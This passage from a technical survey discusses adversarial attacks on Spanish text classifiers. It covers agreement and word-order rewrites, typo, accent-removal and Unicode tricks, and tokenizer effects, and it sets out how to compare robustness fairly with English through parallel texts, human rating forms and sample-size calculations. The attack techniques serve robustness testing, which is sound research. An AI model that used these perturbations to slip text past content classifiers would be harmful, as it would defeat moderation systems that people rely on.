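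An attack built from these rewrites would need little searching. A sentence with five places to apply a rewrite has at most $2^5 = 32$ versions, including the original, so the attack could try them all. It would need a parser to find the subjects and objects, and lists of the verbs that allow each change.

The usual perturbation rate doesn't suit this kind of attack. If an attack changes "La película ganó el premio" to "Ganó el premio la película", comparing the sentences position by position gives a rate of 100%, because every word has moved. Ignoring word order gives 0%, because the words are the same. It is clearer to report the number of rewrites per text and the success rate for each type of rewrite.

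We found no published test of these rewrites on a Spanish classifier, so we don't know which would cause misclassifications. They are worth testing because a successful rewrite could be a valid adversarial example.

### How well models handle agreement

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, tested how well language models know the rules of agreement in 101 languages, including Spanish. Their program took sentences from parsed corpora and replaced the verb, or sometimes the subject, with a form that broke agreement. In English, for example, "The boys walk" became "The boys walks". They produced more than 128,000 pairs and counted how often a model gave the correct sentence the higher probability:

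$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where } P(\text{correct sentence}) > P(\text{incorrect sentence})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

On the languages with the most text online, the largest Llama 3 model averaged 97.8% and the largest Gemma 3 model 98.0%, where guessing would score 50%. Spanish is common enough online to belong to this group, but the averages aren't scores for Spanish alone. On English, the two models scored 99.0% and 98.6%, respectively. Further training as a chatbot made both models worse, and Gemma's average on the same group of languages fell to 94.4%.

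*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test fairly simple, because even small models trained on a single language averaged 95.8% across European languages. The test uses only sentences with a stated subject, so it contains errors like "Yo habla español" but not the change from "Hablo español" to "Habla español". It also doesn't cover ordinary agreement between adjectives and nouns.

Models made more mistakes when their tokenizer split the correct verb form into more pieces than the incorrect one. This suggests that a Spanish attack could try these forms first, though the study measured judgements about grammar and not a classifier's answers.

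A model that has learned the rules of agreement isn't necessarily robust to agreement errors. It might detect that "La trama es lento" is unusual and still classify the review as negative, or the unusual ending might change its answer. *It's Morphin' Time!* suggests that Morpheus succeeds by finding endings that were rare in similar contexts during training. The ability to detect unusual endings wouldn't protect a model against that.

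Models do much worse when linguists choose the hardest cases. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages, including Spanish. Professional linguists wrote the sentences, and only those that misled at least two of five models entered the test. The final set had 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences per language, and the task was to identify whether each sentence contained an error.

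The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences, that means it judged at most 68% of them correctly. The score covers all the languages together, and the sentences were chosen to be difficult, so it is weak evidence of how well the models catch obvious Spanish errors such as "la filme". But the models accepted bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones, so an attack that used one as a grammar checker would let subtle errors through.

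*Evaluating Large Language Models with Tests of Spanish as a Foreign Language* (2024) gave models exams designed for learners. The models understood Spanish well but had difficulty with the subjunctive, the past tenses and the choice between "ser" and "estar". Many of their mistakes resembled those of English speakers learning Spanish. Newer models may have improved, but these are sensible forms to include in an attack.

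Before using a grammar checker to filter adversarial examples, a tester could also measure how many of the unacceptable Spanish sentences it catches in a corpus of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. EsCoLA, published in 2024, is a Spanish counterpart to the English corpus CoLA. MELA has about 46,000 judgements in ten languages, including Spanish.

### Negation in InferES

*InferES* (Kovatchev and Taulé, 2022) is one of the few Spanish datasets with some examples described as adversarial. It contains 8,055 pairs of sentences in European Spanish, and a model has to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Native speakers wrote much of the material in Spanish, so it avoids the unnatural phrasing of datasets translated from English.

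For the adversarial part, two linguists rewrote existing sentence pairs to change their meaning, often by changing what was negated. In one original sentence, the queen told Columbus that she "no descartaba totalmente su plan" ("did not fully rule out his plan"). The linguists replaced "descartaba" ("rule out") with "aceptaba" ("accept"). In the matching sentence, they changed the description of the plan from "no del todo inaceptable" ("not entirely unacceptable") to "no del todo viable" ("not entirely feasible"). They then combined original and rewritten sentences into new pairs and gave each a new label.

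| Test | Always choosing the commonest label | mBERT | BETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split of the full dataset | 36.8% | 69.6% | 72.8% |
| Rewritten pairs | 41.5% | 52.0% | 51.2% |

For the second row, Kovatchev and Taulé trained the models on the rest of the dataset and tested them on the rewritten pairs. Both models scored only about ten points higher than a program that always gives the same answer. BETO's lead over mBERT also disappeared.

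The drop of about 20 points isn't an attack success rate, because the two rows use different texts and training data and, most importantly, the rewriting can change the correct answer. InferES tests whether a model's prediction changes when a small edit changes the correct answer. An adversarial attack tests whether the prediction stays the same after an edit that shouldn't affect it. A model whose predictions didn't depend on negation might resist many attacks and still fail on InferES.

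A Spanish test could change the same sentence in two ways. Changing "Nadie la recomienda" ("Nobody recommends it") to "No la recomienda nadie" adds a negative word without changing the meaning, so a classifier should keep its answer. Changing it to "Todos la recomiendan" ("Everyone recommends it") reverses the meaning, so a sentiment classifier should change its answer.

### Spanish adversarial question answering

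Some Spanish research on question answering uses "adversarial" in yet another sense. Vaca Serrano (2022), in *Adversarial Question Answering in Spanish with Transformer Models*, trained MarIA and another Spanish model, RigoBERTa, on a large collection of questions and then combined their predictions. The questions are adversarial because they are hard to answer. Nobody altered questions that a model had answered correctly, so the scores don't measure how well the models resist an attack.

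*Are Multilingual BERT models robust?* (2021) did alter the texts, inserting misleading statements into the passages that a multilingual model had to search for answers. The tests used seven languages, and average performance fell by 20.3% to 85.6%, depending on the attack. In one successful example, the question was in German, the passage in Spanish and the misleading statement in English. The model took its answer from the English statement, which a reader would notice at once.

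## Spelling, accent and typing-error attacks

An attack can also misspell words instead of replacing them. Starting from "pobre" ("poor"), it can delete a letter ("pobe"), insert one ("pobrte"), swap two neighbours ("porbe"), or replace a letter with a look-alike ("p0bre") or with one from a nearby key ("pobte"). It can use the same search as TextFooler, starting with the most important words.

These edits need no synonym list, tagger or parser, so less can go wrong when adapting them to Spanish. Agreement isn't a problem either if the reader recognises "pobte" as "pobre". Lent points out that such attacks usually imitate typing errors in the Latin alphabet and are hard to adapt to other scripts. In Chinese, for instance, deleting a character can change the meaning. Spanish uses the Latin alphabet, so code written for English already produces mostly believable Spanish misspellings.

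In English, misspellings can work about as well as synonyms on some models. In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) attacked five sentiment classifiers with film reviews. Typing errors produced misclassification rates of 50% to 90% and changed fewer than two words per text on average. BERT-Attack, which replaces whole words, reached 80% to 100% but changed two or three words. Every rate in the study is a multiple of ten, which suggests a very small sample, so the differences between models mean little.

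The typing errors also took more queries, 339 to 381 per text compared with 85 to 135. One reason is that a word has so many misspellings. With an alphabet of $a$ characters, a word of $n$ letters has up to

$$n + (n-1) + (a-1)n + a(n+1) = (2a+1)n + a - 1$$

versions that are one deletion, swap, replacement or insertion away. For "pobre" that is 290 with the 26 English letters, and 367 with ñ, ü and the five accented vowels added. Allowing only letters from nearby keys cuts the number sharply.

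### Adapting the edits to Spanish

Python's standard list of letters contains only the 26 unaccented ones, so an attack that draws random letters from it will never insert "ñ" or "é". Spanish keyboards also differ from US ones, with ñ in place of the semicolon to the right of L and a separate accent key that the typist presses before the vowel. The accent key is to the right of ñ in Spain's layout and to the right of P in the Latin American layout.

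Keyboard layout affects the results as well as the look of the errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program that makes typing errors based on each language's keyboard. It is more likely to alter long words and letters towards the end of a word, and it swaps two letters only if different hands type them. People judged 10 of 15 altered English sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the errors ignored the keyboard. In French the figures were 9.6 and 6.7.

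Models also performed better with the natural errors. When 40% of the words contained errors, a small Gemma model solved 42.7% of a set of school maths problems with natural errors, but only 26.0% with errors that weren't based on the keyboard layout. A Spanish test that uses random letters could therefore make ordinary typing errors look more harmful than they are.

The program doesn't cover Spanish, and adding it would take more than a new layout. To protect numbers, the program skips any word that contains a number word. In Spanish, "dos" ("two") also ends "todos" ("all"), "aburridos" ("bored") and thousands of other plurals, so the program would skip them all. A Spanish version should skip only words that match a number word exactly.

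*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025), a study of Polish, recommends giving each new language its own list of accent and spelling errors. A Spanish list would include common errors unrelated to the keyboard, such as confusing "b" with "v", which sound the same, and leaving out the silent "h". Such errors can produce a different word, as when "tuvo" ("had") becomes "tubo" ("tube").

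Spanish also opens questions with "¿" and exclamations with "¡". Many people leave these out in messages, so deleting the first mark in "¿Te gustó la película?" ("Did you like the film?") attracts little attention. The closing mark has to stay, because without either mark the sentence means "You liked the film". In English, the word order would normally still show that it was a question. Python's standard list of punctuation omits both opening marks, so a program that relies on it may treat "¿Te" as one word.

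### Which accents an attack can drop

Pérez, Furman and colleagues (2021) note in *RoBERTuito* that people use accents inconsistently when they write Spanish online. Removing an accent is therefore one of the least noticeable changes an attack can make, but it can also turn one word into another.

Dropping a mark keeps the meaning if the form left over is not a Spanish word, or if it is a word that can't be read that way in the sentence:

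| Change | What is left | Keeps the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| La película es lenta → La pelicula es lenta ("The film is slow") | Not a word | Yes |
| La trama está bien → La trama esta bien ("The plot is fine") | "This", which doesn't fit | Yes |
| Ella habló del final → Ella hablo del final ("She talked about the ending") | "I talk", which doesn't fit after "ella" | Yes |
| Habló del final → Hablo del final ("He or she talked about the ending") | "I talk", which fits | No |
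| El niño actúa bien → El nino actúa bien ("The boy acts well") | Not a word | Yes |
| Perdí un año → Perdí un ano ("I lost a year") | "Anus", which fits grammatically | No |

The last two rows involve ñ, which is a separate letter in Spanish, not an accented "n". People drop its tilde too, especially on foreign keyboards, but a reader is more likely to notice this than a missing accent.

A dictionary of word forms is enough to apply the first half of the rule, but the second half needs a parser or a Spanish speaker. To be cautious, an attacker could reject every deletion that leaves another word, but would then lose "esta" for "está", which is common and useful. A spelling checker that looks at one word at a time will correct "pelicula" but not "esta".

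How a reader interprets "hablo" also depends on the rest of the text. If a review has all its other accents, the reader will probably read the verb as present tense. If it has none, the reader knows that the spelling doesn't show the tense and will work it out from the context. Removing every accent may therefore preserve the meaning better than removing one, though this needs checking with Spanish readers.

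An attacker who only removes accents has few versions of a text to try. Ordinary Spanish words have at most one written accent, so a review with four accented words has only $2^4 = 16$ versions, including the original. No published study seems to measure how often this fools a Spanish classifier.

### What happens to the tokens

As BETO's handling of "néctar" showed, a missing accent can change the pieces that a Spanish-only model receives.

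In *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, Gorman and Pinter (2024) counted the tokens that multilingual models produce for the second sentence of *Don Quixote*, with and without its six accents and one tilde. Removing these marks reduced the count from 61 to 60 in mBERT, from 57 to 56 in XLM-R and from 63 to 62 in LLaMA. Removing the diacritics from an Arabic sentence cut it from 47 tokens to 12 in mBERT. Spanish accents thus barely affect the length of the input, but the counts reveal little about which tokens changed, and the paper doesn't list the tokens for each word. A tester can compare them by running the victim model's tokenizer on "película" and "pelicula".

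They also give a case where one missing accent changed a model's output. A Spanish-to-Hebrew translation system handled "burlándose" ("mocking") correctly in a sentence with a feminine subject, but used a masculine Hebrew form when the accent was missing. "Burlandose" isn't a word, so the deletion satisfies the rule above. Gorman and Pinter suspect that the unfamiliar spelling kept the system from connecting the word to its subject, but this is a single example.

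Accented letters allow an even less visible edit. A computer can store "é" as one character or as "e" followed by a separate accent character, and the two look identical on screen. An attack could switch the "í" in "película" from one form to the other, and the model might receive different tokens. A simple defence is Unicode normalization, a standard procedure that converts both forms to the same one. Some systems apply it automatically.

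Other systems strip accents before the text reaches the model, so dropping an accent has no effect, and a success rate of zero would reflect only that preprocessing. The usual procedure also strips the tilde from "ñ", so the model receives "año" and "ano" as the same word.

Removing accents may reduce accuracy only slightly if the model is trained without them. Pérez and colleagues trained versions of their model on about 500 million tweets, including one version with the accents removed from its training text. On most of four Spanish classification tasks, including sentiment and hate speech, this version did about as well as the lower-case version trained with accents. It could therefore suit anyone worried mainly about missing accents. The comparison doesn't show how well a model trained with accents performs on text without them.

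### Typing errors in Spanish and English

The most useful evidence comes from *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025). They searched Wikipedia's edit history for pairs of words that differ by one character and found 8,200 errors in Spanish and 9,370 in English. They trained nine multilingual models on clean text in up to six languages and tested them on clean and misspelt versions of the same sentences. No attacker chose the errors, so the results measure the damage done by ordinary misspellings, not the most damage an attacker could do by searching for harmful ones.

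The table shows accuracy on XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Falcon and BLOOM are generative models trained here as classifiers. The errors affected 14.0% of the English words but 11.0% of the Spanish ones, so the last two columns divide each fall in accuracy by the percentage for that language.

| Model | English, clean → misspelt | Spanish, clean → misspelt | English points lost per 1% of words | Spanish points lost per 1% of words |
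|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 82.6 → 71.9 | 79.6 → 71.5 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| XLM-R | 84.8 → 75.2 | 81.9 → 75.2 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Falcon-7B | 90.7 → 84.6 | 86.3 → 80.4 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| BLOOM-7B | 89.5 → 82.5 | 86.6 → 81.4 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| mT5-13B | 91.3 → 86.0 | 88.1 → 83.9 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

All nine models lost more points in English than in Spanish. After adjusting for the amount of noise, the losses were similar in the two languages for mBERT, BLOOM and the largest mT5, while Falcon lost more in Spanish. The four smaller mT5 models, which are not in the table, still lost more in English.

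The division is crude because it treats all words alike. The English text had errors in about twice as many verbs (4,475 compared with 2,240), while the Spanish text had errors in nearly three times as many articles and similar words (2,513 compared with 901). A misspelt article such as "la" does less harm than a misspelt verb, which Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues offer as an explanation for the larger English losses. Their results therefore give no good reason to think that Spanish is either safer or more fragile than English.

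The error lists also include errors other than typos, such as a French example that changes "veux" to "veut", which is a wrong verb ending. The collection method excluded words with "special characters", but the paper doesn't specify whether these include accented letters. If they do, the Spanish list contains no missing-accent errors.

Other tasks gave different results. When the models sorted short commands by purpose, none lost more than 1.4 points in either language. When finding names, BLOOM lost 9.6 points in Spanish and 6.1 in English. But its score on clean text was much higher in Spanish, at 66.4 compared with 45.7, so the relative losses were similar, at 15% and 13%. Training BLOOM on misspelt text halved the Spanish loss to 4.9 points, partly because its score on clean text fell by 2 points.

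An older test, which used keyboard errors made for each language, also found similar scores in Spanish and English. *MultiCoNER v2* (Fetahu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well XLM-R finds and classifies names. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.42 in both languages when only the names contained errors. It scored 0.51 in Spanish and 0.48 in English when only the surrounding words contained errors.

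Newer prompted models have had less testing in Spanish. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 of them in 12 other languages. With errors in 10% of the words, the Gemma models' average score fell by 2.8% in French, 1.5% in German, 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, and rose by 2.0% in English. Spanish resembles French in its alphabet, its accents and the amount of text available for training, so a small loss seems likely, though this is a guess. The effect also varied by task, with the Qwen models' scores barely changing on XNLI at this error rate and scores on maths problems being more sensitive to errors.

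*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) includes Spanish only as a first language that influences the style of English being tested. The models' performance fell more on closed-ended questions in English modelled on Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese speakers. This result concerns how well the models serve Spanish speakers who write in English, and doesn't measure how they handle misspelt Spanish.

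### Two Spanish results that are easy to overread

SpecterOps' *Lost in Translation* (2025), a security company's blog post, tested replacing letters with numbers, as in "d3sacu3rd0" for "desacuerdo" ("disagreement"), in one negative sentence about a book. All three Spanish sentiment models changed their classification. Of the English models, the default one still classified the sentence as negative, while another changed from negative to neutral.

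This shows that the trick can work in Spanish, but one sentence isn't enough to measure a success rate or compare Spanish with English. The Spanish version had 11 letters replaced and the English version had 7. The Spanish original already lacked accents in "opinion" and "habia", and the altered text also contained a stray "aen" in place of "en". Any reader would also notice the numbers in the altered text.

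The other result involved no attack. *SINAI-UGPLN at REST-Mex IberLEF 2025* (Toapanta-Bernabé, García-Cumbreras and colleagues, 2025) describes a team's entries in a competition to sort informal Spanish reviews into six classes. The team's best entry, a version of BETO adapted to emotions, scored 74.86% on their own validation data but 39.81% on the official test. They attribute the drop to dialect and irregular spelling, such as "pesima" for "pésima" ("terrible").

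However, they didn't isolate the cause, and their validation score was probably too high. They had duplicated reviews from the rarer classes before setting aside the validation data, so the same review could end up in both the training and validation data. Ordinary BETO fell even further, from 75.26% to 16.28%. Random guessing among six classes would score about 16.7%, so a fault in the labels or the submitted file is at least as plausible an explanation as misspelt reviews.

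## Comparing robustness in Spanish and English fairly

The misspelling tests by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues altered a larger share of the words in English than in Spanish, so the two tests weren't equally hard. Word-substitution attacks are even harder to match, because the tools they rely on differ between languages. A fair comparison has six steps:

1. Choose texts that exist in both languages.
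2. Train or prompt the same model in both languages.
3. Keep only the texts that the model classifies correctly in both.
4. Give the two attacks equally strict constraints, the same number of candidates per word and the same query limit.
5. Have native speakers judge the altered texts.
6. Report the robustness gap with an interval.

The gap is the Spanish success rate minus the English one, so a positive gap means the attack succeeds more often in Spanish. The comparison is useful only if the Spanish port of the attack works correctly, so its candidate and query counts need checking first.

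### Parallel texts

With parallel texts, a gap in robustness can't arise just because the Spanish reviews happened to be longer or more ambiguous than the English ones. XNLI, the inference test, has 2,490 development items and 5,010 test items in each of 15 languages. SIB200, a topic-classification dataset that Lent used, covers 205 languages but has only 303 development and test texts per language.

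The Spanish half of XNLI is a professional translation from English. Lent cites research showing that translated texts are simpler than texts originally written in the same language, so an attack may work differently on translated Spanish than on ordinary Spanish.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, showed how much the direction of translation matters. Native speakers wrote 2,490 inference items in Spanish for them, and professional translators put these into English. The table gives the accuracy of a large XLM-R model trained on English data:

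| Test items | English | Spanish | English minus Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in English, translated into Spanish (XNLI) | 90.5% | 85.5% | +5.0 |
| Written in Spanish, translated into English | 77.5% | 81.0% | −3.5 |

The model did better in whichever language the items were written in. Suppose that English has an advantage of $L$ points over Spanish, and that original text has an advantage of $T$ points over translated text in either direction. Then

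$$L + T = 5.0 \qquad L - T = -3.5$$

which gives $L = 0.75$ and $T = 4.25$. On this simple assumption, most of the English advantage on XNLI comes from translation. The two sets of items may differ in other ways, and these are accuracies, not attack success rates. But a tester could use the same design for attacks by taking half of the texts from each direction and averaging the two gaps.

Part of the problem is that XNLI's translators translated the two sentences of each item separately. If both English sentences contain "film", one Spanish sentence may use "película" and the other "filme". Models rely heavily on words that the two sentences share.

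Translation errors can also change which answer is correct. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) links them to drops in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points. It also cites an earlier study in which mistranslations reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 6% to 13% on a Spanish version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) is more reassuring, but it only weakly supports using machine translation here. It found that correcting machine translations of its tests into Spanish and Basque by hand made little difference to how the models compared with one another. However, errors in the Spanish text affect every model, so they can distort the gap between Spanish and English without changing the models' ranking.

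Running the Spanish attack on some native Spanish text is therefore also worthwhile, even without an English counterpart. The native-written part of InferES would suit this because it has the same task as XNLI. If the attack succeeds far more or less often there than on XNLI, the measured gap may be a poor guide to ordinary Spanish. *XNLIeu* (2024) provides both a translated and a native test set for Basque.

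How well a translated test can replace a native one depends on what the native test covers. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared how 29 models ranked on translated MMLU questions and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. On a scale where 1 means the same order, agreement ranged from 0.89 for tests close to a school curriculum to 0.51 for facts about Sweden. A Spanish test built on local politics or slang would probably be harder to replace with a translation than one built on general news.

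### The same model in both languages

Comparing BETO with an English BERT would mix the effect of language with differences in the models' vocabulary and training text. A multilingual model such as XLM-R uses the same parameters for both languages, although it was trained on different amounts of each. Any gap in robustness between Spanish and English then describes how that model handles the two languages, and another model might have a different gap.

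For single-language models, Lent used the Goldfish family, which has English and Spanish versions trained on matching amounts of text (5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes). The kinds of text still vary between languages, but the match is closer than between BETO and BERT. The amount of training text affects how often attacks succeed. Across seven well-resourced languages, Lent's version of TextFooler succeeded on SIB200 43% of the time against models trained on 100 megabytes and 34% of the time against those trained on 1,000 megabytes, although both have 125 million parameters.

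Training data can also create a gap between Spanish and English results. Spanish training sets are often machine translations of English ones, and Artetxe and colleagues found that training on translated text changes a model's weaknesses. They trained XLM-R once on original English and once on a machine translation into Finnish, then gave both versions the same English stress tests. The version trained on translated text scored lower on antonyms (64.3% versus 78.4%) but higher on items with misleading shared words (77.8% versus 67.3%). A classifier trained on translated Spanish might therefore differ from one trained on original English for reasons unrelated to Spanish.

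One solution is to translate the English training set into Spanish and back, so that both classifiers learn from translated text. Another is to train a single classifier on both languages. Either way, the tester should repeat the training several times with different random seeds, because each run produces a slightly different classifier.

A prompted model should be run with the same version and settings in both languages. Its instructions can be in either language, so it makes sense to test the Spanish texts with both Spanish and English instructions. If the robustness gap between Spanish and English changes, the language of the instructions explains part of it.

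### Texts classified correctly in both languages

Suppose a model classifies 430 of 500 texts correctly in English, 400 in Spanish and 370 in both. If we attack every text it classified correctly in each language, the English set will include 60 texts whose Spanish versions it got wrong. Many of these are probably borderline cases whose labels are easy to flip, so they could make the model look more fragile in English.

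Keeping only the 370 shared texts avoids this and also removes many mistranslated items. The remaining texts are easier, so the results should include the model's accuracy in each language before the attack. Lent selected correct answers separately for each model and language, so the attacked texts varied.

### Equally strict attacks

Looser constraints can change which of two attacks looks better. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an older attack with a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the best texts found so far. But when Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1%. Similarly, looser constraints in Spanish than in English could make a model look more fragile in Spanish.

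Using the same similarity threshold in both languages doesn't solve this, because the same value can be strict for one set of vectors and loose for another. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) describes a related problem within English. Under a shared word-similarity threshold, TextFooler was by far the most effective of four attacks, because it takes its candidate replacement words from the same vectors used to measure similarity, while the success rate of another attack, BAE, fell almost to zero.

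Sentence encoders can be just as misleading. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) used TextFooler's encoder to measure how similar two altered versions of "This movie is so good" were to the original. The version with "bad" scored 0.90, and the version with "tasty" scored 0.89.

Human judgements provide a common standard. Morris and colleagues used them to choose stricter thresholds for English. To match two languages, a tester could show speakers of each a few hundred candidate replacements in their sentences and ask which ones keep the meaning. The thresholds $\tau_{\text{es}}$ and $\tau_{\text{en}}$ should then satisfy

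$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{similarity} \geq \tau_{\text{es}}) = P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{similarity} \geq \tau_{\text{en}})$$

If speakers accept 80% of the English candidates above 0.70 and 80% of the Spanish candidates above 0.76, the two thresholds are equally strict for comparing robustness.

The English attack may still get more attempts, for example if English words average 12 candidates after filtering and Spanish words average 5. Limiting both to 5 per word makes the attempts more equal and gives a better test of the model. A second run without this limit shows how the attack would perform in practice, where a shortage of Spanish synonyms does protect the model. Any cap on the number of changed words should not count words changed only for grammatical agreement.

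Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, point out that the usual measure of success ignores the number of queries, which can determine whether an attack is practical. A limit of 200 queries per text would treat the two languages almost equally, but ranking the words takes more queries in the longer version of a text and leaves fewer for replacements. Limiting only the queries that test replacements would be a stricter match. Reporting success at several limits shows whether the gap between the languages depends on the limit chosen.

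### Counting only valid successes

Even well-matched attacks may produce more bad sentences in one language. The validity-corrected success rate counts only the successes that are valid adversarial examples:

$$\text{validity-corrected success rate} = \frac{\text{valid successes}}{\text{texts attacked}}$$

This correction can reverse the result, as these invented figures show:

| | Spanish | English |
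|---|---|---|
| Texts attacked | 200 | 200 |
| Successes | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |
| Valid successes | 48 (40% of successes) | 70 (70% of successes) |
| Validity-corrected success rate | 24% | 35% |

The raw rates make the model look more fragile in Spanish. After the correction, it looks more fragile in English.

Herel and colleagues compared two versions of the TextFooler attack on English film reviews and found that their ranking reversed when only altered texts that kept their meaning were counted. The raw success rate was 96.4% with TextFooler's usual encoder and 89.0% with the researchers' own. Five people then judged whether a sample of the altered texts had kept their meaning, and counting only those that had, the estimated rates were 41.5% and 61.4%, respectively. The judges were told to ignore grammatical errors. Doing so would be a mistake in Spanish, where agreement errors are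 one of the main concerns.

The drop can be even larger. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded every time under a loose similarity threshold, but only 6.7% of attempts counted as successes after an automatic check that the altered question still meant the same as the original.

The corrected rate doesn't show whether an attack that stopped at an invalid success could have found a valid one by continuing. A poor Spanish port could therefore make the model look safer than it is. Strict constraints during the search reduce this problem because the attack rejects more bad sentences and keeps looking.

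Rating only some of the successes saves work but adds uncertainty. In the invented Spanish example, the 95% interval around 24% extends about 6 points either way if people rate all 120 successes, and nearly 9 points if they rate a random 50.

### The rating form

A form needs three main questions:

| Question | What the rater sees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which label fits this text? | One version, without its label | The task's labels, or "can't tell" |
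| How natural does this text sound? | One version | 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely) |
| Did the changes introduce a grammatical error? | Both versions | Yes, no or not sure |

A successful attack is valid if most raters choose the original label and most answer "no" to the grammar question. Naturalness is better reported separately, because a sentence can be grammatical and keep its label but still sound odd.

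Raters should answer the label question first, before they see the original. Lent's raters saw the correct topic and the highlighted changes, then judged whether the changes could lead a reasonably trained classifier to a different topic. They therefore had to predict a classifier's behaviour, and knowing the correct topic may have influenced their answers. For the same reason, no rater should see both versions of a text until they have answered the first two questions.

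If the form also asks about meaning, it is clearer to ask whether the changes preserved the meaning than whether the two sentences are "similar". Morris and colleagues warn that people may call sentences similar merely because they share most of their words.

The form should include unaltered texts, because people don't always agree with the official labels. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, participants gave the expected label to only 89% of the original English texts. If Spanish raters find errors in many of the unaltered texts, the translation may be at fault, or the raters may be stricter than the English ones. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people also rated the similarity of two identical texts, which is another useful control. A rater who gives such a pair a low score may not be reading carefully.

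The Spanish raters should come from more than one region. "Cogí el autobús" ("I took the bus") is an ordinary sentence in Madrid, but "coger" is vulgar slang for having sex in Argentina and Mexico. If an attack replaces "tomé" with "cogí", a rater in Buenos Aires may object to a sentence that seems normal to a rater in Madrid. Giving raters an extra answer, such as "natural elsewhere, but not where I live", separates regional usage from real mistakes.

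When the texts come from one country, raters from that country should decide whether the texts are valid, and answers from the other raters show how far the result applies elsewhere. The English raters should come from a similar mix of countries. If they all come from one country and the Spanish raters come from three, the Spanish raters will object to texts for more varied reasons.

### How many texts are enough

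Small samples can hide fairly large gaps. Lent attacked 134 texts on average for each combination of model and language. The large XLM-R had an average attack success rate of 26% on SIB200 in well-resourced languages. As an illustration, the 95% interval for a rate of 26% on 134 texts is

$$0.26 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{134}} = 0.26 \pm 0.074$$

or about 7 points either way. For the difference between two independent samples of this size, the margin is about 10 points, so a true gap of 5 points would usually go undetected. Repeating the training with new random seeds doesn't solve this, because the attacks still use the same small pool of texts.

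A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 26% and 31% needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.26 \times 0.74 + 0.31 \times 0.69)}{(0.31 - 0.26)^2} \approx 1{,}270$$

texts per language, all classified correctly before the attack. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting a real one. XNLI is large enough for this, but SIB200 isn't. Przybyła and colleagues limit their attack sets to around 400 texts because some attacks are expensive to run. At that size, the margin for the difference would be about 6 points.

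Parallel texts reduce the number needed. If the attack tends to succeed or fail on both versions of a text, the tester can concentrate on the pairs where the outcomes differ. Suppose that an attack on 1,000 pairs gives these invented results:

| | English succeeds | English fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish succeeds | 200 | 110 |
| Spanish fails | 60 | 630 |

The success rates are 31% in Spanish and 26% in English. Let $b$ be the share of pairs where only the Spanish attack succeeds (0.11) and $c$ the share where only the English one does (0.06). The gap and its 95% interval are

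$$(b - c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}} = 0.05 \pm 0.025$$

so the gap lies between about 2.5 and 7.5 points. Treating the texts as two independent samples would give a wider interval, from about 1 to 9 points. With this much overlap, about 525 pairs would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, instead of 1,270 texts per language. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, pairing would save nothing.

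The same formula works for validity-corrected rates if people rate every success and only the valid ones are counted. This is a lot of work, since the 1,000 pairs above produced 570 successes, and having three people rate each one would require 1,710 sets of judgements in total.

Some datasets also contain related items. In Artetxe and colleagues' Spanish set, each opening sentence appears with three different second sentences, so the 2,490 items contain only 830 separate openings. Treating the items as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. A bootstrap can correct this by randomly drawing whole groups of items that share an opening, with replacement, and recalculating the gap. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

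Even if the interval for the gap between Spanish and English includes zero, the model may be less robust in one language. Suppose the tester decides in advance that gaps smaller than 5 points don't matter. An interval from −2 to 4 points would then support treating the languages alike, but one from −6 to 8 would be inconclusive because it includes gaps larger than 5 points.

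## What experiments across languages have found

Several experiments have run attacks built for English on other languages, including Spanish. None of those described below meets every condition of a fair comparison, and most include Spanish only as one of several languages. They can still show whether ported attacks work outside English, and they put rough limits on how much Spanish might differ from English.

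### Spanish among the well-resourced languages

Lent ran the largest of these experiments, with more than 3,000 classifiers and two topic datasets. The texts in SIB200 come from Wikimedia's news, travel and children's sites, and those in Taxi1500 come from the Bible. The main results cover the 45 languages that all eight victim models had seen in pretraining. Seven of these languages count as well-resourced: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish.

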